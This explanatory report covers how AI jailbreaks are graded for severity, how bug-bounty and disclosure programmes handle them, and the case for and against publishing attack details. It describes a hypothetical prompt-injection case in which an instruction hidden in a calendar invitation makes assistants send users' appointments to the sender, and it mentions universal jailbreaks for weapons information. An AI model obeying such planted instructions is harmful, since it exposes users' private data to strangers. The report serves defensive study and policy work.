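If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. A technique that works first time on hundreds of tasks, or that thousands of people have shared, is still CJS-0 if free tools do all those tasks just as well. If the gain is above zero, the grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. The grader can raise this level but can't lower it.

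Anthropic gives some reasons for raising a jailbreak's severity grade. One answer may be dangerous enough on its own, for example if the model finds a new critical vulnerability in software that many organisations use. The developer may have no quick fix. Or the jailbreak may combine with other known flaws to do more damage than any of them would alone.

In Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's technique produced no capability gain, which would make it CJS-0. An official who doubted those tests would score it higher, so the scale would not have settled the argument in June. It might have made the argument more productive, though, because both sides could have run other available models to see whether they could do the same thing, rather than repeating their positions on whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

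### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a logging component that many Java programs use, and an attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a short piece of text. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this vulnerability.

Suppose the jailbreak happens in December 2021 and no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The attacker gains something he could not have had otherwise, so the jailbreak is severe. If it happens today, the model does the same thing, but Log4Shell is famous and every scanner detects it, including free ones. The jailbreak is then CJS-0 because the capability gain is zero.

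The 2021 case also shows why the total sets only a minimum level. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth, so if this jailbreak could find only Log4Shell, its total might be too low for a vulnerability that exposed so many servers. The grader could then raise the level for the first of Anthropic's reasons.

Most real cases will be less clear-cut than this example. When a vulnerability becomes public, finding it stops being valuable almost at once, but many system owners take weeks or months to install the fix. A jailbreak that got a model to write a reliable exploit could still help attackers during that time. The grader therefore has to check how much existing tools already help with the specific task the jailbreak unlocks, even if the vulnerability is widely known.

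### What CVSS measures instead

The scale is comparable to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry has used for about two decades to give software flaws a base score from 0 to 10. Part of the score depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit, for instance whether an attacker can reach it over the internet or needs an account or the victim's help. The rest depends on the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether the attacker can alter data) and availability (whether the attacker can stop the system working). A flaw that causes no such damage scores 0 however easy it is to exploit, much as a jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0. Both scales have severity bands that run from none to critical.

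Log4Shell has a CVSS base score of 10, the maximum. The score stayed at 10 after scanners could detect the flaw, because a server that still has it is in as much danger as before. CJS grades a model's help in finding the flaw rather than the flaw itself, so that help can rate 0 even though Log4Shell scores 10 on CVSS. A CVSS base score holds for years, but a CJS level becomes less reliable as it ages.

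CVSS scores are also easier to check. Anyone with the software can find out whether exploiting a flaw requires a password, but to score capability gain, the grader needs to know what every widely available tool and model can do that month.

Security teams have also learned from twenty years of CVSS that a high base score doesn't mean attackers will use the flaw. Two newer systems deal with this. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a series of questions that lead to a decision, such as whether to fix the flaw now or wait for the next routine update. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses what people who score jailbreaks can learn from all three.

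Combining severity and likelihood in a single number can be a mistake. The first two CJS axes describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two describe how soon an attacker is likely to use it. The grader adds the four scores, so a jailbreak that helps only slightly but that anyone can look up may get the same total as one that greatly helps experts but is hard to find. The developer might want to respond to the first by adjusting a classifier the following week, and to the second by calling in the safeguards team the same night.

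Other jailbreak scores leave out capability gain altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI models, calculates a score out of 10 from the share of vendors affected (*V*), the share of models affected (*M*), the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to (*R*) and the average quality of the answers (*F*):

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*).

A jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces answers of 80% quality scores 6.95. The calculation is simple and anyone can repeat it. But a technique that got excellent answers from every vendor's models on every subject would score 10 even if the same answers were in any library, whereas the CJS approach would then score it zero.

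### Changes since July

Anthropic still described its draft as an early one in late November 2026, but the idea has already spread. That month the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware described the framework as strikingly similar to Anthropic's proposal but could not confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped to write it.

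The Forum's framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four factors: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It groups the first two as severity and the last two as likelihood, but adds all four scores together. To score 3 for scope, a jailbreak must work without redesign in at least two unrelated areas, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It scores 3 for deployment if a novice can use it with little effort to carry out an automated attack, and 0 for discovery if finding it takes privileged access, specialised computing equipment or a great deal of money.

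Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest of the rating. The maximum improves on a plain sum, since it should keep a jailbreak that gives attackers almost nothing from getting a high rating merely because it is famous and easy to use. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that the developer should handle it through its usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

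Kumari's *Explained* reports that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and has invited comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the framework until then. So the companies that would use a common scale have largely agreed on what to measure, but it isn't yet clear whether two graders would give the same jailbreak the same score.

### Who does the grading

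Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models. A company that advertises how well its safeguards withstood outside testers damages its reputation by admitting to a serious jailbreak, so it has a reason to give low severity grades. They want developers to publish criteria detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply. They also want an appeal to an independent expert, with published statistics on how often developers overrule the expert. In the longer run, they want an independent organisation to do the grading.

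The rule that graders can raise a level but not lower it gives less protection than it seems to, because it applies only after scoring. A developer that wanted a low grade could score the capability gain as zero, and the other three axes would not count. Capability gain is therefore the score that most needs an outside check. In cybersecurity this is fairly practical, since a body such as CAISI could give the same code to several models and compare the results. But it would first need access to the jailbreak, which the developer usually controls.

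An outside grader could also be biased. Finders want high grades, especially if a bounty depends on them, and officials who have just suspended a product would find it awkward to grade the jailbreak at zero. Published criteria would help limit bias in either direction.

### A baseline that moves

Grading against existing tools means one developer's weak safeguards can lower the severity grade of another's jailbreaks. In FAR.AI's test, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a search costing more than $14,200 found none for Fable 5. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool, a jailbreak of Fable 5 provides no capability gain on any task that Grok does equally well. The Forum seems to count such models. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum reasons that a jailbreak for flooding a website with traffic adds little when attackers can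 already buy that service or use a model with fewer safeguards.

This is realistic about attackers, who would go to Grok. But suppose five companies' models can all be jailbroken to do the same harmful thing. Each company can correctly say that its own jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can do with the other four. All five jailbreaks therefore score zero and no company has to fix anything, even though fixing all five would take the ability away from attackers. A scale meant to help one developer decide what to fix first is therefore a poor guide to the danger to the public.

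Because of the baseline, a grade can also become too low over time. If a developer puts a more capable model behind the same classifiers, a technique that used to produce only simple bug reports might reveal vulnerabilities that no other tool can find. Someone has to regrade old jailbreaks whenever a new model comes out, including those that scored zero, which nobody had much reason to track.

### Publication and the score

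A jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability once it is public and can get zero if a trusted finder keeps it secret. A researcher who posts one online may therefore raise its severity without changing how it works. That makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since more attackers can use a public technique. CVSS similarly lets graders adjust a flaw's score according to whether anyone has published an exploit.

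The finder's discretion may slow down the fix. If she reports a serious jailbreak privately and tells nobody else, it can get a lower severity level than if she had posted it, and the developer may put other work first. The lower level also rests on the assumption that no attacker has found the same technique, which neither she nor the developer can know. In *Taking Stock*, about one software flaw in eight had a second finder before the fix became public.

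The zero rule limits this effect. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0 even after it is published, so a developer cannot cite the scale to claim that publication made it severe.

### Harms outside the scale

Both scales cover only cyber misuse. Anthropic excludes fraud without malware, most financial crime, and tricks that only reveal the instructions a developer has given its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want shared standards for other catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological weapons. Capability gain would be much harder to score for these risks. A grader can check whether two models can find the same software vulnerability by running both and testing their answers on a computer, but nobody can safely test two sets of instructions for a weapon. The grade would therefore depend on specialists' opinions of how much each set would help.

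The scales also don't fit prompt injection. A fraudster whose email makes the assistant send him a customer's password-reset message can get into the customer's accounts, even though the model hasn't given him any hacking ability and his email may work only against that product. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by consequences such as unauthorised access or automated actions, whatever technique caused it. That rule is better for the email assistant, and CVSS, which scores what an attacker can read, alter or stop, comes closer to it than a jailbreak scale does.

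## Reporting a flaw: where to send it and on what terms

A developer can't grade or fix a flaw until someone reports it in enough detail to reproduce it. Suppose a researcher is testing an AI calendar assistant made by a company called Alder. She finds that an instruction hidden in a meeting invitation can make the assistant send the user's appointments to the invitation's sender. She then tries the same invitation on assistants from two competitors, Birch and Cedar, using calendars filled with invented appointments. It works on both, though less often.

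### What a usable report contains

If she told Alder only that its assistant leaks calendars, an engineer might try a few invitations of his own, see nothing happen and close the report. A usable report would look more like this:

| Item | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The name and version of the model and the app, with the date and time of each test |
| Access route | Alder's phone app, on a paid account in Canada, with calendar access switched on |
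| Steps | The exact invitation, the user's request and the settings, starting from a new conversation |
| Success rate | 12 of 20 tries at Alder, 7 of 20 at Birch, 2 of 20 at Cedar |
| Impact | The sender receives a week of appointments, and the user sees no warning |
| Other systems | Birch and Cedar are affected; a fourth assistant resisted all 20 tries |
| Publication | She has told nobody else and hopes to publish in 90 days |

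The access route matters because developers offer the same model in many forms. Longpre and colleagues, who studied existing reporting forms before building FLARE-AI, give the example of Claude, which has several families, versions and modes. People reach it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, version, access route and user's location, which determines which local laws apply. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

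The number of tries matters most for Cedar. If the attack works on Cedar 10% of the time, an engineer who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.9⁵). He might conclude that the researcher was mistaken, unless he knows from the report to expect about two successes in 20 tries.

The publication plans of the person reporting a flaw help developers decide how quickly to act. People who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that this information was critical, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for it on the forms the researchers examined.

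Some evidence should never go into a report. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, possessing or sending them may be a crime, whatever the finder's motive. Few of the forms warned people about this.

### OpenAI's three bounties

*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a public bounty for AI misuse and safety risks that may not count as conventional security flaws. The bounty covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account bans. Quinn, a reporter at the news site DIGIT, puts the top reward at $7,500.

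A hijacking must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. If all three companies in the example had this rule, only Alder would pay, and even that isn't certain. If the attack's true success rate at Alder is 60%, an engineer who tries it ten times will see fewer than five successes about one time in six.

The threshold keeps engineers from spending time on one-off failures, but it's a poor measure of danger. At a 35% success rate, a criminal who sends the invitation to 1,000 Birch users would get about 350 calendars. The rule makes more sense for deciding whom to pay than what to fix, and a finder whose attack works a third of the time still has reason to report it.

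OpenAI treats general jailbreaks as out of scope, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone can find with a search engine. It may still reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

OpenAI's older Security Bug Bounty pays much more. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. Bonuses for well-documented reports and for researchers with a good record can raise the total to $172,000. The midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average.

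Which bounty program a flaw falls under can therefore matter a lot to the finder. OpenAI wants people to use the security bounty for flaws that let users reach data beyond their permissions, and the safety bounty for hijacked agents. The calendar attack resembles both, since an outsider hijacks an agent to obtain data he has no right to see. The two teams can pass reports to each other, so the researcher wouldn't lose her report by choosing the wrong form, but she can't be sure which rewards would apply.

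The third bounty covers biology and is private. In *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), OpenAI turned its GPT-5.5 programme into a continuing one for its frontier models, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required participants to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation.

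### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

Anthropic also keeps its biology bounty private. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers accepted participants up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to harmful biological questions. They can submit reports at any time. Anthropic gives them free access to its latest model with the current classifiers on, for authorised testing only, so they don't risk their own accounts. An earlier round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, tested classifiers the company had not yet released.

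Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They may not disclose any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix. They also may not reveal the questions, the details of the classifiers or who the other participants are. But Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is far more open. Anthropic announced it in July 2026, in the same post as the draft severity scale. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing a date with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

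| Programme | Main subject | Who can take part | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents and other misuse | The public | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Conventional security flaws | The public | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants, under an NDA | $50,000 |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants, under an NDA | $35,000 |
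| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic opened the cyber programme because of outside pressure, and that the difference in severity between cyber and biological risks doesn't explain why their terms differ. The timing is consistent with outside pressure, since the programme appeared within weeks of the US government's suspension of Fable 5. But Anthropic could have a safety reason for the different terms as well. If a jailbroken model reveals a software vulnerability, the software's owner can fix it, but nobody can fix the biology that makes a pathogen dangerous.

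Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that someone with a biological jailbreak who doesn't want to sign the NDA has nowhere safe to report it directly to a developer. That is slightly too strong in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's May 2026 policy for its public security bounty excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for them and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. In the policy, Anthropic also promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days and not to sue researchers it decides have acted in good faith. The policy doesn't make clear whether either promise covers a jailbreak sent to that address.

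### Companies that leave jailbreaks out

Google announced a dedicated bounty for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). By then, according to SecurityWeek, researchers had earned more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products. SecurityWeek reported that the new programme excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. Longpre and colleagues describe a narrower exclusion. In their account, Google divides attacks through prompts into four categories, accepts three of them and sends people who find content violations to other channels. Whether Google would pay the calendar researcher depends on which description applies.

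Google's explanation is that a bounty is the wrong format for problems with a model's output. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it as saying these problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree with Google because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. The Fable 5 case supports their view, at least for one technique. Within three weeks of the suspension, Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the method in the Amazon report.

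Google has a better argument against paying for jailbreak reports. A bounty usually rewards a finder for a distinct flaw that nobody has reported, but people can reword a jailbreak endlessly. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, about 2,000 people produced more than 62,000 successful attacks in a month. A company that paid for each jailbreak would need strict rules on duplicates. Companies could still accept the reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks.

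An earlier version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible, such as using it to find a vulnerability that a public scanner would detect. Like the zero rule in Anthropic's severity scale, such an exclusion lets a company reject a jailbreak report because a competitor's model would give the same answer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools built into Google's product. They could give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and had no way to describe the method that produced it. A separate form for reporting illegal content warned that Google might take no action. These tools may work for a user who sees one offensive answer, but they don't work for someone who has found a method that gets hundreds of dangerous answers.

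SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also excludes model issues from its bounty, but gives an email address for reporting them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. Meta excludes jailbreaks too, according to the same essay.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may avoid answering reports because they fear lawsuits. A written record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. As evidence of this fear, they note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited liability, though the company later retreated from that support. The testimony shows that at least one developer cared about liability, but it doesn't explain why a different company failed to answer an email. An outsider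 couldn't tell whether that company feared lawsuits or had an understaffed team.

A finder can also report a flaw to an independent bounty program. According to the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, Mozilla's 0DIN takes reports about any company's models, and can coordinate with others and disclose findings publicly. Its form has ten fields, nine of them required, and doesn't allow anonymous reports. After the Fable 5 suspension, 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* claimed that 0DIN already knew of 11 jailbreaks for the model. 0DIN had a reason to advertise its collection, and the number alone doesn't show whether any of the jailbreaks would have helped an attacker.

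### What 264 vendors' policies cover

To find out how common these gaps are, Piao and colleagues used lists of AI products in nine categories from Gartner, a market research firm. After removing duplicates, they had 264 companies. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt, a standard file in which a website can say how to report a flaw. They found no policy for 96 companies, or 36%. If Alder, Birch and Cedar were picked at random from the list, the chance that all three had a reporting channel would be about 26%.

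The other 168 companies had some kind of document, but only 48 of the 264 mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by subject. Two of the researchers independently sorted a random sample of 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The policies most often covered flaws that resemble theft or a break-in. They covered violations of ordinary security goals in 91% of cases and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, in 90%. They covered adversarial examples in 80% of cases, but harmful output in only 45% and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, in 17%. Jailbreaks were among the flaws least often covered, at 27%.

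Piao and colleagues classed 46 companies as proactive, because they made clear which AI reports they accept, and 115 as silent, because their policies didn't mention AI reports. They called the remaining 103 restrictive, which includes both companies that reject AI reports and those with no channel. Of these, 96 had no channel, so most seem never to have published a policy, rather than to have decided against AI reports.

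The study also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving 47 of the companies, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Most incidents concerned harmful content, while companies and academic researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. Journalists and users contribute to the database, so it probably overrepresents visible failures. A company whose model has been copied, for example, may not know, and has little reason to announce it if it does. Even so, a member of the public who wants to report what an AI system said is likely to find that the company's policy focuses on technical vulnerabilities instead.

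Archived versions of the policies showed that no company mentioned AI vulnerabilities until 2018, and that companies generally took up the subject later than researchers and after incidents had occurred. A company without a policy may still answer a polite email, and Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI shows that a published address doesn't guarantee an answer.

### Sending one report to three developers

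The calendar researcher now has to find three channels and fill in three forms that require different information. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. OpenAI's bounty form had seven fields, while MITRE's had 53 (MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government). Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight had some way to coordinate with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors.

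Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and the bounty platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted enough information to act on. To meet both needs, the FLARE-AI form requires only six answers and shows further questions only when they apply, up to a total of 30.

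The form begins with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve sexual images of children? The researcher would answer no, yes and no, and then get questions about possible attackers. If she answered yes to the third question, the report would stop there and she would be directed to the proper authorities.

Next she would name the three assistants, and FLARE-AI would show her the policies they might have violated. It would turn her answers into a single file that other organisations' software can read, and suggest relevant developers, security bodies and incident databases to send it to. She could pick Alder, Birch, Cedar and CERT/CC, and FLARE-AI would send the file to each of them, either by email or directly into the recipient's reporting system. She could also download the file and send it herself. FLARE-AI keeps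 no copy, which limits what a thief could steal from it, although the recipients would still hold the details of an unfixed flaw.

This would save her hours of typing, but each company would still decide how to handle the report. Birch could call it out of scope, and Cedar could ignore it. The three companies might also want different publication dates. If Alder fixed the flaw in two weeks and let her publish, her article would show attackers how to use it against Birch and Cedar. If she waited for all three, Alder's users wouldn't learn for months that strangers may have read their calendars. CERT/CC handles this kind of conflict for ordinary software, which is one reason to send it the report too.

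Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Its designers watched security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had found before, and corrected problems such as unclear terms and the lack of an "unknown" option. This is good evidence that people can use the form, but it doesn't show that developers will act on the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who welcome the project, say that depends on developers choosing to engage.

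### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

If the researcher had found a universal biological jailbreak, the NDA would be her biggest concern. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main objection is that it has no end date. An ordinary embargo ends after a few months, and in the meantime the finder can still warn others privately. Under the biology NDAs, a finder needs the developer's consent to speak even after the developer has fixed the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this protects companies' reputations more than it protects the public, who can't learn how often jailbreaks succeed or how long fixes take.

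Companies that run conventional security bounties increasingly use NDAs too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, the bounty specialist who criticised the Fable 5 suspension, asking why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation about its own faults, perhaps without pay. Commenters on Hacker News, an online forum, made similar complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. One said the work suited them but an NDA was a lot to ask. We can't tell from a few comments how many capable testers stay away, but developers should worry if even a handful of the people able to find such jailbreaks refuse to look.

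The NDAs also make it unclear whether a finder may warn another developer. This is odd in Anthropic's case, because the company asks in its general disclosure policy that people who find a vulnerability affecting several AI services report it to each of them. In its public security bounty, it promises never to restrict such reports. Someone who finds a flaw in Anthropic's website has clearer permission to warn OpenAI than someone who finds a biological jailbreak that works on both companies' models.

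Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. The company aims to share details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of other flaws after 45 days, or once a patch is out.

The developers have said little in defence of their terms. In its rules, Anthropic says only that the NDA protects the programme's confidentiality. But secrecy about biological and chemical findings is reasonable. The test questions show what a weapon maker would most need to know, and a developer that wants to reuse them has to keep them secret. The answers stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the jailbreak, whereas an exploit for a patched program is useless against anyone who has installed the patch. A "resolved" jailbreak may also work again after some rewording, or on a model from a company that doesn't know about it. Developers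 also can't undo a mistaken disclosure.

These are good reasons to keep the questions, prompts and answers secret, perhaps permanently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept most of this. The NDA they propose would still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but finders could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Finders could also inform governments and other affected developers at any time.

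The disagreement is therefore narrower than the complaints suggest. A rule that stops a finder from warning a second developer is hard to defend on safety grounds, since it leaves that developer's model exposed. Rules against general descriptions are easier to defend, because even one sentence about how a biological jailbreak worked could show others where to look. But a finder could leave out the method and say only that she found a universal jailbreak in March and that the developer fixed it in May. That would help the public judge the safeguards and give an attacker almost no useful information.

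Overly strict secrecy terms may also lead to more disclosure. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many people who find jailbreaks already post them on X rather than sign an NDA. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Because an NDA binds only those who sign it, stricter terms may increase a developer's control over cautious researchers while reducing its control over everyone else.

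### A clearinghouse

Besides better NDAs, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, cover a wider range of harms, and share data on jailbreaks with one another. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes now run all year, and the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it.

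In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports for every developer. They model it on CERT/CC, because no single company can bury a report that CERT/CC has received. The clearinghouse would check finders' identities and have them sign the more limited kind of NDA. It would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, with help from outside specialists, then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish and pay her from a fund that developers contribute to. It would also publish statistics on how often people jailbreak each model, how serious the jailbreaks are and how long fixes take.

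With the calendar flaw, this would spare the researcher most of the negotiation. Alder, Birch and Cedar would hear about the flaw on the same day and work to the same deadline. She would get one grade and one payment instead of arguing with three companies about whether her attack worked often enough. Cedar couldn't safely ignore the report, because the statistics would show that it hadn't fixed the flaw.

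The clearinghouse would face serious problems. It would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models at once, so a break-in could do more damage than one at any single developer. The developers would pay for the bounties, which could make the clearinghouse reluctant to embarrass them. It would also have to decide how long to wait for the slowest company. If the embargo lasts until every developer has a fix, one company can delay publication for the rest. If it ends sooner, users of the unfixed models lose its protection. CERT/CC sets a publication date in advance for software flaws, but that works less well for open-weight models, because downloaded copies will never get the developer's fix.

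Notifying governments at the same time as developers may be the hardest part for companies to accept. A developer that remembers the Fable 5 suspension may not want officials to hear of every new jailbreak before its own staff have examined it. If the clearinghouse graded each jailbreak before notifying anyone, officials would at least receive an independent opinion of its severity too. But grading takes time, and the developer should hear immediately about any jailbreak serious enough to concern a government.

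## The case for and against publishing attack details

The calendar researcher has told Alder, Birch and Cedar about her attack and now has to decide what to tell everyone else. She could announce only that a hidden instruction made three assistants leak appointments, or she could post the exact invitation. Few people would object to the announcement, but publishing the invitation is disputed because it could help defenders test their products and also help a stranger rob someone.

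### What publication is supposed to achieve

The best-known case for publishing everything is security specialist Bruce Schneier's 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"*. It argues that secrecy depends on two false assumptions: that hackers can't discover flaws on their own, and that companies will spend time and money fixing flaws the public doesn't know about. In *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* (2008), Schneier added that information can leak even when someone suppresses the research.

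He overstates the point about hackers if he means it to apply to any given flaw, since only about one in eight flaws in *Taking Stock* had a second finder before the fix became public. But a finder usually can't tell whether someone else has also found her flaw. If attackers are already using it, her silence mainly keeps the victims from knowing about it.

Schneier argues that software companies treat a flaw as a public-relations problem because it hurts their customers much more than it hurts the company. By his account, researchers used to report flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced flaws without the details, and companies called them "theoretical". Companies started fixing flaws only when researchers published the full details. Schneier agrees that giving a company advance notice is a good idea, but he thinks it works only because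 the researcher can still publish.

The threat to publish is weaker for the most dangerous AI flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a powerful jailbreak isn't safe to post on social media, because criminals could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it. A company that receives a chemical-weapons jailbreak from a responsible researcher can be fairly sure that she won't publish it, however long the company takes. She can still embarrass the company by announcing that the jailbreak exists, but the company can then call it theoretical.

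Publication also reaches people the finder cannot contact. Alder's customers could disconnect their calendars until the fix arrives, and a small company with a similar assistant could test the invitation on its own product.

Publishing attack details also lets outsiders check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much Amazon's technique could do, and few others could test it. Schneier thinks that without such checks, companies exaggerate their products' security and customers don't know what to ask for. He quotes with approval a Dutch court's finding that the damage to the chipmaker NXP came from making and selling a flawed chip, not from the article that exposed its weaknesses.

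### What a written method gives away

*How Full Disclosure is Like Torture* (Rich, 2007), posted on the Securosis security blog the month Schneier's essay appeared, argued that full disclosure helps criminals more than their victims. Most users lack the time or skill to protect themselves, so they have to wait for the company's fix even if they know about the flaw. Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, called disclosure a marketing ploy that had produced a "grey-market economy in exploits", according to *seeking comments on disclosure articles* (2007), a notice on the Bugtraq mailing list.

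Rich's objection applies especially strongly to jailbreaks, because the people they endanger may never have used the model. Alder's customers can at least disconnect their calendars, but someone who might be poisoned with a chatbot's help can't protect herself by reading about the jailbreak.

The developer may also have no complete fix to release. Schneier's argument depends on pressure producing a patch, but the developer of an open-weight model can't patch downloaded copies, and the developer of a hosted model may manage to block only some versions of the attack. If the attack also works on other developers' models, pressure on one developer doesn't protect the others' customers.

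Finally, a written method helps people who could never have worked it out themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to use AI models to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. This complicates both sides' arguments, because it shows that some dangerous people already know about jailbreaks, as Schneier would expect, but also that they think written or taught methods are worth having.

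### Counting attacker-days

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff between these considerations. Suppose ten attackers know about a flaw, and the developer will take 180 days to fix it if the details stay private. Ten attackers times 180 days is 1,800 attacker-days, a rough measure of the attackers' opportunity.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an AI system. If she publishes the details, 200 attackers will learn them, but the developer will hurry and fix the flaw in 7 days. If she reports it privately, the fix will take 30 days. She could also publish the details and then discover that the flaw can't be fixed.

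| What happens | Attackers | Days counted | Attacker-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps quiet | 10 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Publication, fix in 7 days | 200 | 7 | 1,400 |
| Private report, fix in 30 days | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Publication, no fix | 200 | 180 | 36,000 |

Publication is slightly better than silence if the fix takes 7 days. The break-even point is 1,800 / 200 = 9 days, so publication would be worse if the fix took 10 days. In general, publication reduces attacker-days only if it speeds up the fix by a larger factor than it increases the number of attackers. Here it increases the number of attackers by a factor of 20, so the fix has to come more than 20 times as fast.

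A private report is much better than either, provided the developer acts on it. If the developer ignores it, the total goes back to 1,800. Let *q* be the chance that a private report gets a fix in 30 days. The expected total is then

300*q* + 1,800(1 − *q*),

which is below the 1,400 for immediate publication whenever *q* is above about 27%. The finder doesn't need much faith in the developer to try a private report first.

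In this example, carrying out Schneier's threat to publish can make things worse for the flaw in question. Suppose the finder reports the flaw privately, waits 90 days for a developer who does nothing, and then publishes and gets a fix in 7 days. The total is 10 × 90 + 200 × 7 = 2,300 attacker-days, which is 500 more than if she had stayed silent. But if carrying out the threat persuades the next developer to fix a similar flaw in 30 days instead of 180, it saves 1,500 attacker-days there. The policy does more good than harm because of its effect on other developers, so a finder who looks at each flaw separately may never see the reason for it.

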